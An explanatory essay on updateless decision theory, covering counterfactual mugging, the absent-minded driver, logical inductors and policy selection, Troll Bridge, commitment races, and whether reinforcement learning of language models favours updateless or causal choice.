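A symmetric version of the problem makes refusing look worse. Omega asks for \$100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent \$10,000 if it would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain \$9,900, while one that always refuses gains nothing. After seeing either result, an updateful agent will still keep its \$100, because the reward depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

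Updateless agents can still learn from evidence. Demski and colleagues describe a version in which Omega first demonstrates a coin of unknown bias by tossing it several times. On the actual toss, Omega asks for \$10 if the coin lands on one side and offers \$100 if it lands on the other. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same demonstration tosses. If the agent estimates from them that Omega will ask for money with probability $h$, the policy of paying is worth $100(1-h)-10h$, so the agent should pay when $h$ is below 10/11.

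Suppose instead that Omega gives the \$100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration the agent might have seen. Being willing to pay after one demonstration then raises the chance of receiving the \$100 after all the others. Because the coin is fair on average, this willingness is worth \$50 times the probability of that demonstration and costs at most \$10 times the same probability. The best policy is therefore to pay regardless of what the demonstration showed. The agent should base its decision on the tosses only if Omega's prediction also takes them into account.

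### Two copies that have to choose differently

To solve counterfactual mugging, an agent must use its earlier beliefs, but it doesn't need to compare whole policies. The agent has only one decision to make, so UDT1, Wei Dai's original algorithm, can solve it by scoring one reply at a time. UDT1 gives paying a score of \$4,950, so it pays.

Dai later found a problem that UDT1 gets wrong. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets \$10; otherwise they get nothing.

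When copy 1 considers choosing A, it has to work out what this implies about copy 2, which runs the same algorithm. If A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry B implies B, and neither choice earns anything. If A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then B implies A, and both choices earn \$10. Either way, UDT1 is indifferent and may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

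UDT1.1 sets the number aside and compares all four mappings from numbers to choices.

| Choice for number 1 | Choice for number 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | \$0 |
| B | B | \$0 |
| A | B | \$10 |
| B | A | \$10 |

Two mappings tie for best, but both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they settle on the third row, copy 1 looks up its number and chooses A, while copy 2 chooses B. If each copy tossed a coin instead, they would succeed only half the time.

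Learning its number gives a copy no information about the payoffs, so earlier and updated beliefs work equally well here. A copy that had updated on being number 1 would also succeed if it compared whole mappings. Dai's example shows why an agent might need to optimise the whole policy at once, but it gives no reason to avoid updating.

Demski and colleagues give a similar example in which one option is clearly better. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If UDT1 gives probability $g$ to pressing green on the other occasion, green is worth $10g$ and red $5(1-g)$. Red looks better whenever $g$ is below 1/3, so an agent that expects to press red will press red both times.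 UDT1.1 compares the four complete policies and presses green both times.

This comparison is easy with only four policies. But Demski and colleagues accept that nobody can build a powerful agent that chooses its whole policy in one computation, because realistic agents have to do some new computation when a situation arises.

They also note that UDT1 would press green every time if the two occasions looked identical to it, because a single decision would then determine both button presses.

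### The absent-minded driver

An agent that tries to work out where it is has trouble when occasions are identical. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver in a bar, planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether one has already gone by.

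If the plan cannot include randomness, the driver can either exit at every intersection, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, for a payoff of 1, so the best plan is to continue. But a driver who follows this plan and reaches an intersection should think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then appears to be worth $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot4=2$, so the driver wants to change the plan despite having learned nothing unexpected. But a driver who would exit at any intersection must be at the first one, where it is better to continue.

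Randomness improves the plan but doesn't remove the problem. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, the expected payoff is

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25. Following Isbell (1957), Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising at the moment of choice can beat every fixed plan only if the agent might encounter what looks like the same situation twice.

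Now let $\alpha$ be the probability, as the driver sees it at an intersection, that this is the first one. The expected payoff seems to be

$$\alpha\,[4p(1-p)+p^2]+(1-\alpha)\,[4(1-p)+p],$$

and the best $p$ is $(7\alpha-3)/6\alpha$, or zero if that is negative. A driver who follows the plan reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the best $p$ is now 1/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at every intersection would earn only 1 on average. The apparent improvement would cost a quarter of the plan's value.

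One fault in this calculation is that it holds $\alpha$ fixed while changing $p$, although $\alpha$ depends on $p$. A reader of Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) corrected this by setting $\alpha=1/(1+p)$, which gives

$$\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p}.$$

This is highest at about $p=0.53$, where the driver earns about 1.28 per trip, still less than 4/3. As the reader explained, the formula counts a trip twice if it reaches both intersections, even though it pays only once. Every trip that pays anything reaches both, so the numerator is twice $V(p)$. Dividing by $1+p$ then gives an average per intersection, but the driver is paid per trip. Some philosophers still defend 0.53 as the right choice for a driver who has just seen an exit.

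Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox. In their analysis, the driver controls only the choice at the current intersection and has to take the choice at the other as given. If the driver continues with probability $q$ at the other intersection and $p$ at this one, the expected payoff is

$$\frac{p(4-3q)+q(4-3p)}{1+q}.$$

Increasing $p$ changes the numerator at a rate of $4-6q$, which is zero when $q=2/3$. A driver who expects to follow the plan at the other intersection therefore has no reason to depart from it at this one. *The Forgetful Passenger* calls it a general phenomenon that the best decision at the planning stage is also best at the time of action.

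Dai's post points out that a choice can be best at each intersection, given the choice at the other, without being part of the best plan. The same is true of pressing the red button twice. Dai asked why the driver shouldn't remember the plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out. Updateless decision theory does this without calculating the probability of being at the first intersection. In the comments, Dai conceded that leaving this probability out made the solution less satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

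*Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics that their original target was the standard model of decisions with imperfect recall. They had also mentioned an interpretation of Isbell's that involves no forgetting, in which an organisation may have to give the same instructions to several employees who act at different times. If head office tells two employees to continue with probability 2/3, each can follow the instruction without knowing who acts first.

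### Should the agent keep to the earlier policy?

For the driver, careful calculation removes most of the conflict between the best policy and the best action. In counterfactual mugging, both calculations are correct. The policy of paying had an expected value of \$4,950 before the coin toss, and paying now costs \$100. People disagree about which figure to use when choosing.

One argument for paying is that, had the coin come up heads, an agent that refuses would have missed out on \$10,000 and would wish it were the sort of agent that pays. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that anyone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when tails comes up. Another wondered how much this depends on the human tendency to form habits.

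Another argument is that updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. An updateful agent that expected to meet Omega would want to bind itself in advance or replace its way of deciding. It would want to do the same to make its threats credible. Once another party has broken an agreement, an updateful agent gains nothing from retaliation that also harms itself, so others have little reason to believe that it will retaliate.

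Demski and colleagues prove that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself if outcomes depend only on its outward behaviour. Any such policy produces the same behaviour as some policy without self-modification, which UDT1.1 could have chosen directly. The theorem shows that updateless choice is stable, but a defender of updating can deny that stability makes a choice rational.

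The case for refusing is that the agent knows the coin came up tails, so the \$10,000 belongs to a possibility that didn't happen. By Nesov's own description, nothing the agent does can change that. Demski and colleagues compare updateless choice to a utilitarian concern for one's possible selves, in which the self that loses the toss gives up money for the self that wins. An agent that cares only about what may still be true has no such concern, and it is hard to find an inconsistency in its values. It would get nothing in the symmetric game, but its defender can reply that Omega had settled the reward before the agent chose.

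Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, raises a similar objection to functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. Suppose one box contains \$1,000, and a predictor puts \$1 million in a second, transparent box if it expects the agent to take only the second. The agent can see the million, so taking both boxes would bring in an extra \$1,000. Under functional decision theory, the agent should still leave the \$1,000, because an agent that took both would probably have found the second box empty. Schwarz objects that this treats what the agent can plainly see as irrelevant.

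Schwarz also criticises the method of calculation. Applying the theory requires supposing that a mathematical function gives a different output from the one it actually gives, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out the probabilities under such an impossible supposition. Counterfactual mugging avoids much of this difficulty because its description includes exactly how Omega's payment depends on the agent's policy, but we seldom have such a description of a real situation.

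Anyone who favours the earlier beliefs also has to decide how early they should be. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which gives \$10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay Omega. If $p$ is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is the better policy only when

$$4{,}950\,(1-p)>10{,}000\,p,$$

or when $p$ is below about 33 percent. An agent that reasons from the moment after meeting Omega, but before learning the result of the toss, can ignore No-mega. An agent that goes back to before the meeting cannot. Going back further can also mean relying on beliefs that the agent formed with little time to think, a difficulty that Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) takes up.

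On a third view, the \$4,950 is a good reason to commit before the toss, but not a reason to pay without having committed, so an agent that signed the contract should pay, and one that never had the chance should keep its money. If the agent expects to meet similar predictors later, it can commit now to paying them. Advocates of updateless choice reply that an agent doesn't need a contract if it already chooses whatever it would have wanted to commit to. But this assumes that an agreement the agent would have made binds it as firmly as one it actually made.

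One commenter tested that assumption with an everyday story. A company is selling \$100 tickets for a \$10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and Bob asks you for his \$100. Another commenter said you would owe it to him, since the ticket was worth \$5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth keeping, and that you may want him to do the same again. The story also doesn't establish that Bob would have handed over the prize only to someone who would have repaid him for a losing ticket. You may therefore feel that you should pay for ordinary reasons that Nesov's example excludes.

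If Omega will examine the finished system, both the commitment view and the updateless view imply that a designer who chooses the system's policy before the toss should build it to pay, because the coin hasn't landed and building the system is itself a commitment. The views differ about an agent that nobody built for this purpose and that first hears of the game after losing the toss.

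## How can an agent choose a policy before it has had time to think?

An updateless agent judges policies by the beliefs it held before receiving its input. It still has to calculate which policy is best given those beliefs, and the result of a calculation is also information. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π. An odd digit counts as tails, when Omega asks for \$100, and an even one as heads, when it rewards agents that would have paid. To an agent that hasn't worked out the digit, the two cases are equally likely, so the policy of paying is worth \$4,950, as it was before the coin toss. If the agent first works out that the digit is odd, paying is worth −\$100, as it is after a coin lands on tails, even though the agent has only done arithmetic and observed nothing new.

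The agent can't ignore the results of all its calculations, because it needs one of them to find that paying is worth \$4,950. It will choose badly if it chooses a policy before thinking, but if it thinks first, it has already updated on the results of that thinking.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be certain of the axioms of arithmetic but unsure about a digit of π. The axioms imply every true statement about the digits, and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical uncertainty, which only observation can reduce, from logical uncertainty, which thinking can reduce. In an example from slides by Garrabrant and colleagues, the probability that an unseen ten-sided die shows a 7 stays at 10 percent however long someone thinks about it. The probability that the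 tenth digit of √10 is a 7 should also start at 10 percent, but it might fall to 1 percent after a day's thought and to zero with unlimited time.

### Beliefs as market prices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues define it using an imaginary stock market. Each statement $\phi$ has a share that is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On day $n$, the inductor sets a price $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1, which is also its probability for $\phi$, and has to buy or sell at that price. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements as the days pass.

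The traders in this market are programs that place orders in response to each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose running time on day $n$ is polynomial in $n$ can exploit the market.

This condition has many consequences. One, proved in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), is that every price must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60. It would never risk more than 40 cents, and its profits would grow without limit.

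The inductor can also learn patterns long before the theorem prover reaches the individual cases. Suppose the prices of the statements that a slow program will output 0 and that it will output 1 add up to \$1.50. A trader can sell one share of each and will have to pay out at most \$1, because at most one of the statements can be true. The inductor therefore learns to keep such pairs of prices from adding up to more than \$1 before anyone has had time to run the program. It also learns to give each distant digit of π a 10 percent chance of being a 7, if no fast method can predict those digits.

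Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the condition, but they describe their algorithm as impractical. It wastes computation and does not choose which questions to spend computation on. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so they put almost no limit on how bad its beliefs can be after a short time.

### Choosing early and acting late

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses the same inductor at two times, an idea Demski outlined earlier in *Predictable Exploration*. The agent runs the inductor for a short time $f(n)$, uses the inductor's beliefs at that point to choose a policy, and then keeps the inductor running until time $n$. The policy is a program that takes the later beliefs, $\mathbb P_n$, and returns an action. For example, if $f(n)=\log_2 n$, an agent with a million steps chooses its policy after about 20 steps.

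Writing $m$ for $f(n)$, the policy that looks best at the early time is

$$\text{best}_n=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb E_m\big[\,U(x)\mid f(x)=m,\ \text{policy}(x)=p\,\big],$$

and the agent's action is $p(\mathbb P_n)$ for the chosen policy $p$. $U(x)$ is the payoff in decision problem $x$. The formula uses $x$ instead of $n$ because $n$ may be so large that no statement about it is on the market yet. The agent therefore estimates how well each policy would do in any problem where it would be choosing at time $m$.

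The agent occasionally picks a policy at random, which Demski calls exploration. Without it, an agent choosing between \$5 and \$10 might start out believing that taking the \$10 would cost it money. It would then never take the \$10 or find out that it was wrong. The list of candidate policies also has to grow slowly. Otherwise, most of the estimates are poor and the policy that looks best is probably overrated. When the list grows slowly, a trader has time to find the highest-rated policies and bet against them, which corrects their prices.

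When the agent chooses a policy, it only has to judge how well a program that uses its later beliefs will do, without predicting those beliefs. Demski and colleagues take a similar requirement from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who argued that an agent must be able to trust its later decisions without knowing what they will be.

In the mugging with a digit of π, policy selection eventually leads the agent to pay if the digit is too hard to work out by time $f(n)$. When the agent chooses its policy, the two cases still look equally likely, so paying has an expected value of \$4,950. By time $n$ the agent may know that the digit is odd, but it follows the policy and pays anyway.

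The method also works with a predictor weaker than the agent. In the two-box problem that Schwarz discussed, suppose the second box is closed, so the agent can't see whether the predictor has put the \$1 million in it. The predictor runs the inductor for $g(n)$ steps, fewer than $n$, so the agent can repeat the calculation and find out whether the million is there. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes then brings in an extra \$1,000. But even a weak predictor will eventually learn that an agent that reasons this way takes both boxes, and will leave the second one empty.

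If $f(n)$ is small enough compared with $g(n)$, the predictor has time to reproduce the agent's choice of policy. The agent chooses after its beliefs imply that the prediction will match its policy, but before it knows the prediction. It therefore decides to take one box and gets the million. If the predictor needs to be only 95 percent confident to put in the million, the best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95 percent of the time, which earns nearly \$50 extra on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point of doubt costs the agent \$10,000 and gains it \$10, so it should always take one box.

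A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why choosing a policy early is harder for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent would have to stop thinking early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and there is probably no time that meets both conditions. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger reasoner without proving that reasoner sound, so the inductor probably does have time to choose.

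### The choice of f

Suppose a digit takes 500 steps to work out and $n$ is a million. An agent that chooses its policy after $\log_2 n$, or about 20, steps doesn't know the digit yet and will pay, while one that chooses after $\sqrt n$, or 1,000, steps knows the digit and will refuse if it is odd. A slower-growing $f$ lets the agent ignore more of what it should ignore, but the agent has to choose using worse beliefs, since the inductor's prices may be close to arbitrary after 20 steps.

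Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that pays even when the digit is easy to compute also has to take crazier possibilities seriously, and it might give up control to beings that people don't think exist. But an agent that chooses its policy too late might miss chances to cooperate.

In some problems, no $f$ is early enough. For example, someone might examine an agent's code and run it only if they can predict that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses a policy before it knows whether it exists, it will decide to plant them. But if its starting information includes facts about itself, it can work out before choosing that it exists, and planting then seems only to make it worse off.

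In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage, in which the agent runs the inductor to time $f(f(n))$ and uses those beliefs to decide how its beliefs at $f(n)$ should select a policy. With a million steps and a logarithmic $f$, the first decision would come after about four steps. Demski replied that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. Martín Soto, another commenter, had tried similar arrangements with Demski. He agreed that extra stages can help in particular cases, but pointed out that they also give very early beliefs more influence, and that someone still has to decide how fast $f$ should grow.

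Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for the agent to recognise one.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" and admits to having no principled way to choose $f$. Soto argues that no general solution is possible, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky in its starting beliefs.

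### Troll Bridge

Demski is fairly sure that policy selection fails on the Troll Bridge problem, whatever $f$ is. Sam Eisenstat did most of the analysis. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. It seems the agent should cross whenever it is not exploring.

The trouble comes from Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement $S$ is true if it is provable, then the system can prove $S$. Let $S$ be the statement that crossing leads to a payoff of 0. Suppose that the theorem prover has proved $S$ by time $f(n)$, and that the agent crosses anyway. Staying would look better, since 5 is more than 0, so the agent must be exploring. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is 0. So $S is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem the system can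 prove $S$. From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores. The troll blows up the bridge each time, so the agent's experience seems to confirm the proof.

A slower-growing $f$ only delays this, because the agent eventually has time to find the proof under any $f$ that keeps growing. Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a similar agent that might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. The size of the loss from an explosion barely matters. In a version where staying is worth 0, the agent gives up a payoff of 10 even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in an explosion.

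One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane, and Demski replied with an example from chess. A player has to work out what a move would lead to without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise, a good move can look mad just because the player always avoids it. A simpler learning agent that does no logical reasoning can avoid this problem. If it starts out confident that the bridge is safe, it crosses without needing to explore and keeps getting the payoff of 10.

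The researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the argument works for a logical inductor, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. Demski expected this trader to lose its money as soon as the theorem prover showed that crossing was bad, at least in an inductor whose prices jump to 100 percent when a statement is proved. He agreed that someone should check the argument more thoroughly.

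### What would happen if π were different?

In the mugging with a digit of π, Omega has to predict what the agent would do if the digit were different. A world in which π has a different digit is harder to describe than one in which a coin landed the other way. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, argues that this makes the problem unfair. An inductor's traders calculate π in countless ways, some of which are hard to recognize. To make the inductor believe in a false digit, Omega would have to alter all of these calculations, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

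Omega could change only the calculations it recognises, but then Omega's prediction would depend on how the agent calculates. Suppose the real digit calls for a reward, so Omega simulates the agent with a false digit that calls for payment. If most of an inductor's wealth belongs to traders whose calculations Omega misses, the inductor still believes the real digit. It can therefore tell that it is in a simulation and pays, so it gets the reward in the real world. If Omega changes most of the traders' calculations, the inductor accepts the false digit, refuses to pay and gets nothing.

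The post also gives a partial answer to the question of how long to think before choosing. Suppose Omega pays \$2 if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid \$1 if it were 0. The agent can first look at another bit, which matches the important one 75 percent of the time. Always paying is worth

$$0.5\times2-0.5\times1=\$0.50.$$

If the agent looks first and sees a 1, being willing to pay is worth $0.75\times2-0.25\times1=\$1.25$ on average. If it sees a 0, being willing to pay would lose \$0.25 on average, so it should refuse. The two cases are equally likely, so looking first is worth \$0.625.

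This works only if Omega keeps the first bit the same when it imagines a different second bit. More generally, an agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy for the rest. The post proves this for ordinary probabilities, but the proof doesn't quite cover logical inductors. The agent also has to know what the predictor will hold fixed, and working that out may take a lot of thought.

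### Planned and unplanned observations

*UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of posts by the pseudonymous Diffractor, explains why an agent can't plan its response to everything. A planned observation, such as an incoming message, is one the policy already contains a response for. An unplanned observation affects the agent's action but has no entry in the policy. Unplanned observations include the agent's own estimates of how good each action is and how much a choice in one situation affects the others.

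The agent could add those estimates to the things it plans for. But this would make the policy much larger, and to fill in the new entries the agent would need more calculations, whose results it wouldn't have planned for either. Even without the estimates, 20 yes-or-no observations can occur in about a million combinations, and there are about $10^{12}$ ways for a choice in one combination to affect another.

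In each situation, Diffractor's algorithm therefore uses its current estimates to shift towards actions that would improve the overall result, including effects on other situations. It doesn't try to plan for its own estimates. Diffractor proves that, under strong assumptions, mixing in a little of this algorithm is at least as good as mixing in a little of any other. However, Diffractor could not get the algorithm to work with a logical inductor.

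### Racing to commit

Choosing before thinking becomes more dangerous when several agents do it. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) discusses this using the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An updateless driver can commit to going straight, and an updateful driver who learns of this will swerve. But if both drivers are updateless, each wants to commit before the other does. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The drivers then have less time to choose a whole policy, even though that is harder than choosing one action.

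Soto develops this argument in Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. The danger is a trapped prior, an early belief that discourages the agent from doing the thinking that would correct it. For example, let swerving be worth 0, going straight 10 if the other driver swerves, and a crash −100. If $p$ is the probability that the other driver will swerve, committing to go straight is worthwhile when

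$$10p-100(1-p)>0,$$

or when $p$ is above about 91 percent. A driver who starts out with a probability of 95 percent expects to gain 4.5 by committing. A little more thought might show that the other driver is reasoning in the same way. But thinking first gives the other driver time to commit, so by the first driver's early beliefs it may look like a mistake. If both drivers start with these beliefs, they both commit and crash.

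Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem was how the earlier self decides which future actions may depend on what the agent learns. Different starting beliefs lead to different decisions, and agents that decide differently may fail to coordinate.

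Another reader thought an updateless agent could avoid trapped priors by continuing to improve its policy. The standard for judging policies would stay fixed, but the agent would keep searching and always act on the best policy it had found so far. The search could include updateful policies, so the agent should do at least as well as an updateful one. This would also address a weakness Demski saw in policy selection, where the agent chooses a policy early and can't reconsider it.

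Earlier in the same exchange, Soto had considered a related proposal, in which agents reason about one another to agree on a joint policy, and objected that an agent's early beliefs can discourage it from thinking about what others will do. A continuing search faces the same difficulty if it involves such thinking. Soto had also pointed out that in a complicated world an agent's starting beliefs will leave out a great deal. The fixed standard comes from those beliefs, so a longer search can find a policy that scores higher by the standard but can't correct the standard. In the mugging with a digit of π, the digit also has to count as uncertain under the standard even after the search has revealed it. Someone still has to decide which mathematical facts to treat this way, which is the same difficulty as choosing $f$.

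A simpler proposal is to update on every calculation but not on observations. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking. It will refuse to pay when the mugging depends on a digit it can work out, but the commenter who proposed the rule was willing to accept that loss. Soto doubted that calculations can be sharply separated from observations, and also doubted that other agents would give up the advantages of committing early. By 2019 Demski had also come to think that it still made sense to ignore observations but not calculations, though Demski was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. Demski suggested that an agent might instead learn from experience to act as an updateless agent would in the problems that updateless decision theory gets right.

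## Do trained language models choose as if committed to a policy?

An updateless agent has to choose its policy using beliefs it formed before it had time to think. A trained network seems to avoid this difficulty, because it doesn't choose its own policy. Developers settle on one set of weights before any real message arrives, and those weights determine the reply to every message. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward

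$$J(\theta)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,R(x,a),$$

where $P(x)$ is how often input $x$ appears in training, $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives reply $a$, and $R(x,a)$ is the reward.

This average looks like the score UDT1.1 gives a policy. It covers every input, and the frequencies stay the same when a particular input arrives. So one might expect training to produce updateless behaviour. For example, a network trained equally often on the heads and tails sides of counterfactual mugging would earn more on average by paying.

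But $R(x,a)$ depends only on the input and the reply, so updateful and updateless choice earn the same average. Updateless behaviour can earn a higher average only if the reward in one episode depends on what the network does, or would do, in others. The learning rule must also credit that dependence, so that if paying on tails raises the reward on heads, paying on tails becomes more likely.

Most language-model training has no such dependence. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of a text that already exists, and its score depends only on that prediction. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program checks each answer without regard to the model's answers to other problems. Training of this kind doesn't favour either way of choosing, so when the model is later given a problem involving a predictor, its response has to come from elsewhere, such as what people have written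 about similar puzzles.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where the reward and the next situation can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving looks better. But if the cars are always careful and everyone knows it, people start cutting them off, as some human drivers already do.

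The name comes from Newcomb's problem, the earlier choice between taking one closed box and taking both boxes. Bell and colleagues use small payoffs and a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, one-boxing earns 10 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing earns 15 with probability $p$ and otherwise 5. One-boxing is therefore worth $10p$ on average and two-boxing $5+10p$, which makes the average reward of the whole policy

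$$J(p)=p\cdot10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p.$$

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. Yet for any fixed $p$, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing.

A value-based learner estimates the reward of each action from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it starts by one-boxing 90 percent of the time. Its estimates approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the closed box less often, and the estimates fall towards 0 and 5. Two-boxing still has the higher estimate, so the learner keeps choosing it and ends up earning 5.

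Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent is following that policy. They prove that any policy a value-based learner settles on must be ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps meeting. The proof assumes that the learner's value estimates become accurate and that it eventually chooses only the actions with the highest estimates. If a better action existed under the final policy, the learner would come to rate it higher and switch to it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

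The theorem still allows a learner to go on taking one box by luck, because it may stop trying the second box before finding out that it pays more. The learner's choice also depends on what the predictor guesses. If the predictor guesses the particular action, including the result of any randomising, and is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6, so a learner will learn from experience to take one box.

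A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In another of their examples, Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits there. Avoiding Death is worth 10, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, and meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability $q$, the average reward is $20q-15q^2$, five times the absent-minded driver's formula. It is highest at $q=2/3$, which is also the only ratifiable policy. In simulations, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found this policy. A learner that almost always picks its top-rated action can't settle there, because it never mixes the two actions in the right proportion.

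Some problems have several ratifiable policies, and a learner can settle on a bad one. For example, an agent might play a copy of itself in a game where each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable there, even though both would get more by always choosing A. This is the same problem as pressing the red button twice. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss scores −10 and a win scores 1, the simulated learners kept cycling and never settled on a policy.

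### What policy-gradient training leaves out

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which Bell and colleagues left for later work. These methods raise the probability of outputs that earned more reward than expected and lower the probability of the others. For Newcomb's problem, a short calculation shows which way they push. The average reward $5+5p$ rises by 5 for each unit of $p$, and that slope has two parts:

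$$\frac{dJ}{dp}=\underbrace{10p-(5+10p)}_{\text{switching actions}}+\underbrace{10p+10(1-p)}_{\text{changing the prediction}}=-5+10.$$

The standard method compares the rewards of sampled actions and treats those rewards as fixed, so it estimates only the part equal to −5. It therefore moves the network towards taking both boxes, although moving it the other way would raise the average reward. For the same reason, it would train a network to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

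Another learning rule could do better. A developer could make two slightly different networks, let the predictor respond to each, and keep the one with the higher average reward. This comparison includes both parts of the slope. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies in this way and usually settle on the best policy they consider.

The related field of performative reinforcement learning studies environments that react to the learner's policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove that repeated training converges to a stable policy under certain assumptions about how the environment reacts. They extend the result to a learner that only takes gradient steps. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, which is close to being ratifiable, but another policy may still earn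 more once the environment reacts to it. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the policy that earns the most. Its proof includes an error term that disappears when the environment doesn't react to the policy.

### A language model trained against its copies

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning on problems like Newcomb's would make a language model favour causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* studies this question in Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI. Two copies of the model each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A copy that cooperates loses one point and gives the other copy two, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

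Since the copies have the same weights and the same prompt, they cooperate with the same probability, $c$. The average payoff is

$$c\,[c-(1-c)]+(1-c)\cdot2c=c,$$

so the best policy is always to cooperate. The training method generated 16 responses to each prompt, scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the responses that beat the group's average.

Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and scores $7/15$, or about 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores $24/15$, or 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. The same happens with any mixture of cooperators and defectors. As defection spreads, the average payoff falls from 0.75 towards zero, but the method never compares this group with a more cooperative one.

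Training would have reinforced cooperation if it had given every response its group's average reward and compared groups with one another. But each copy that cooperated would then raise its own reward whatever the other copies did, so causal decision theory would also recommend cooperating. The model would therefore learn to cooperate without learning to choose like an updateless agent.

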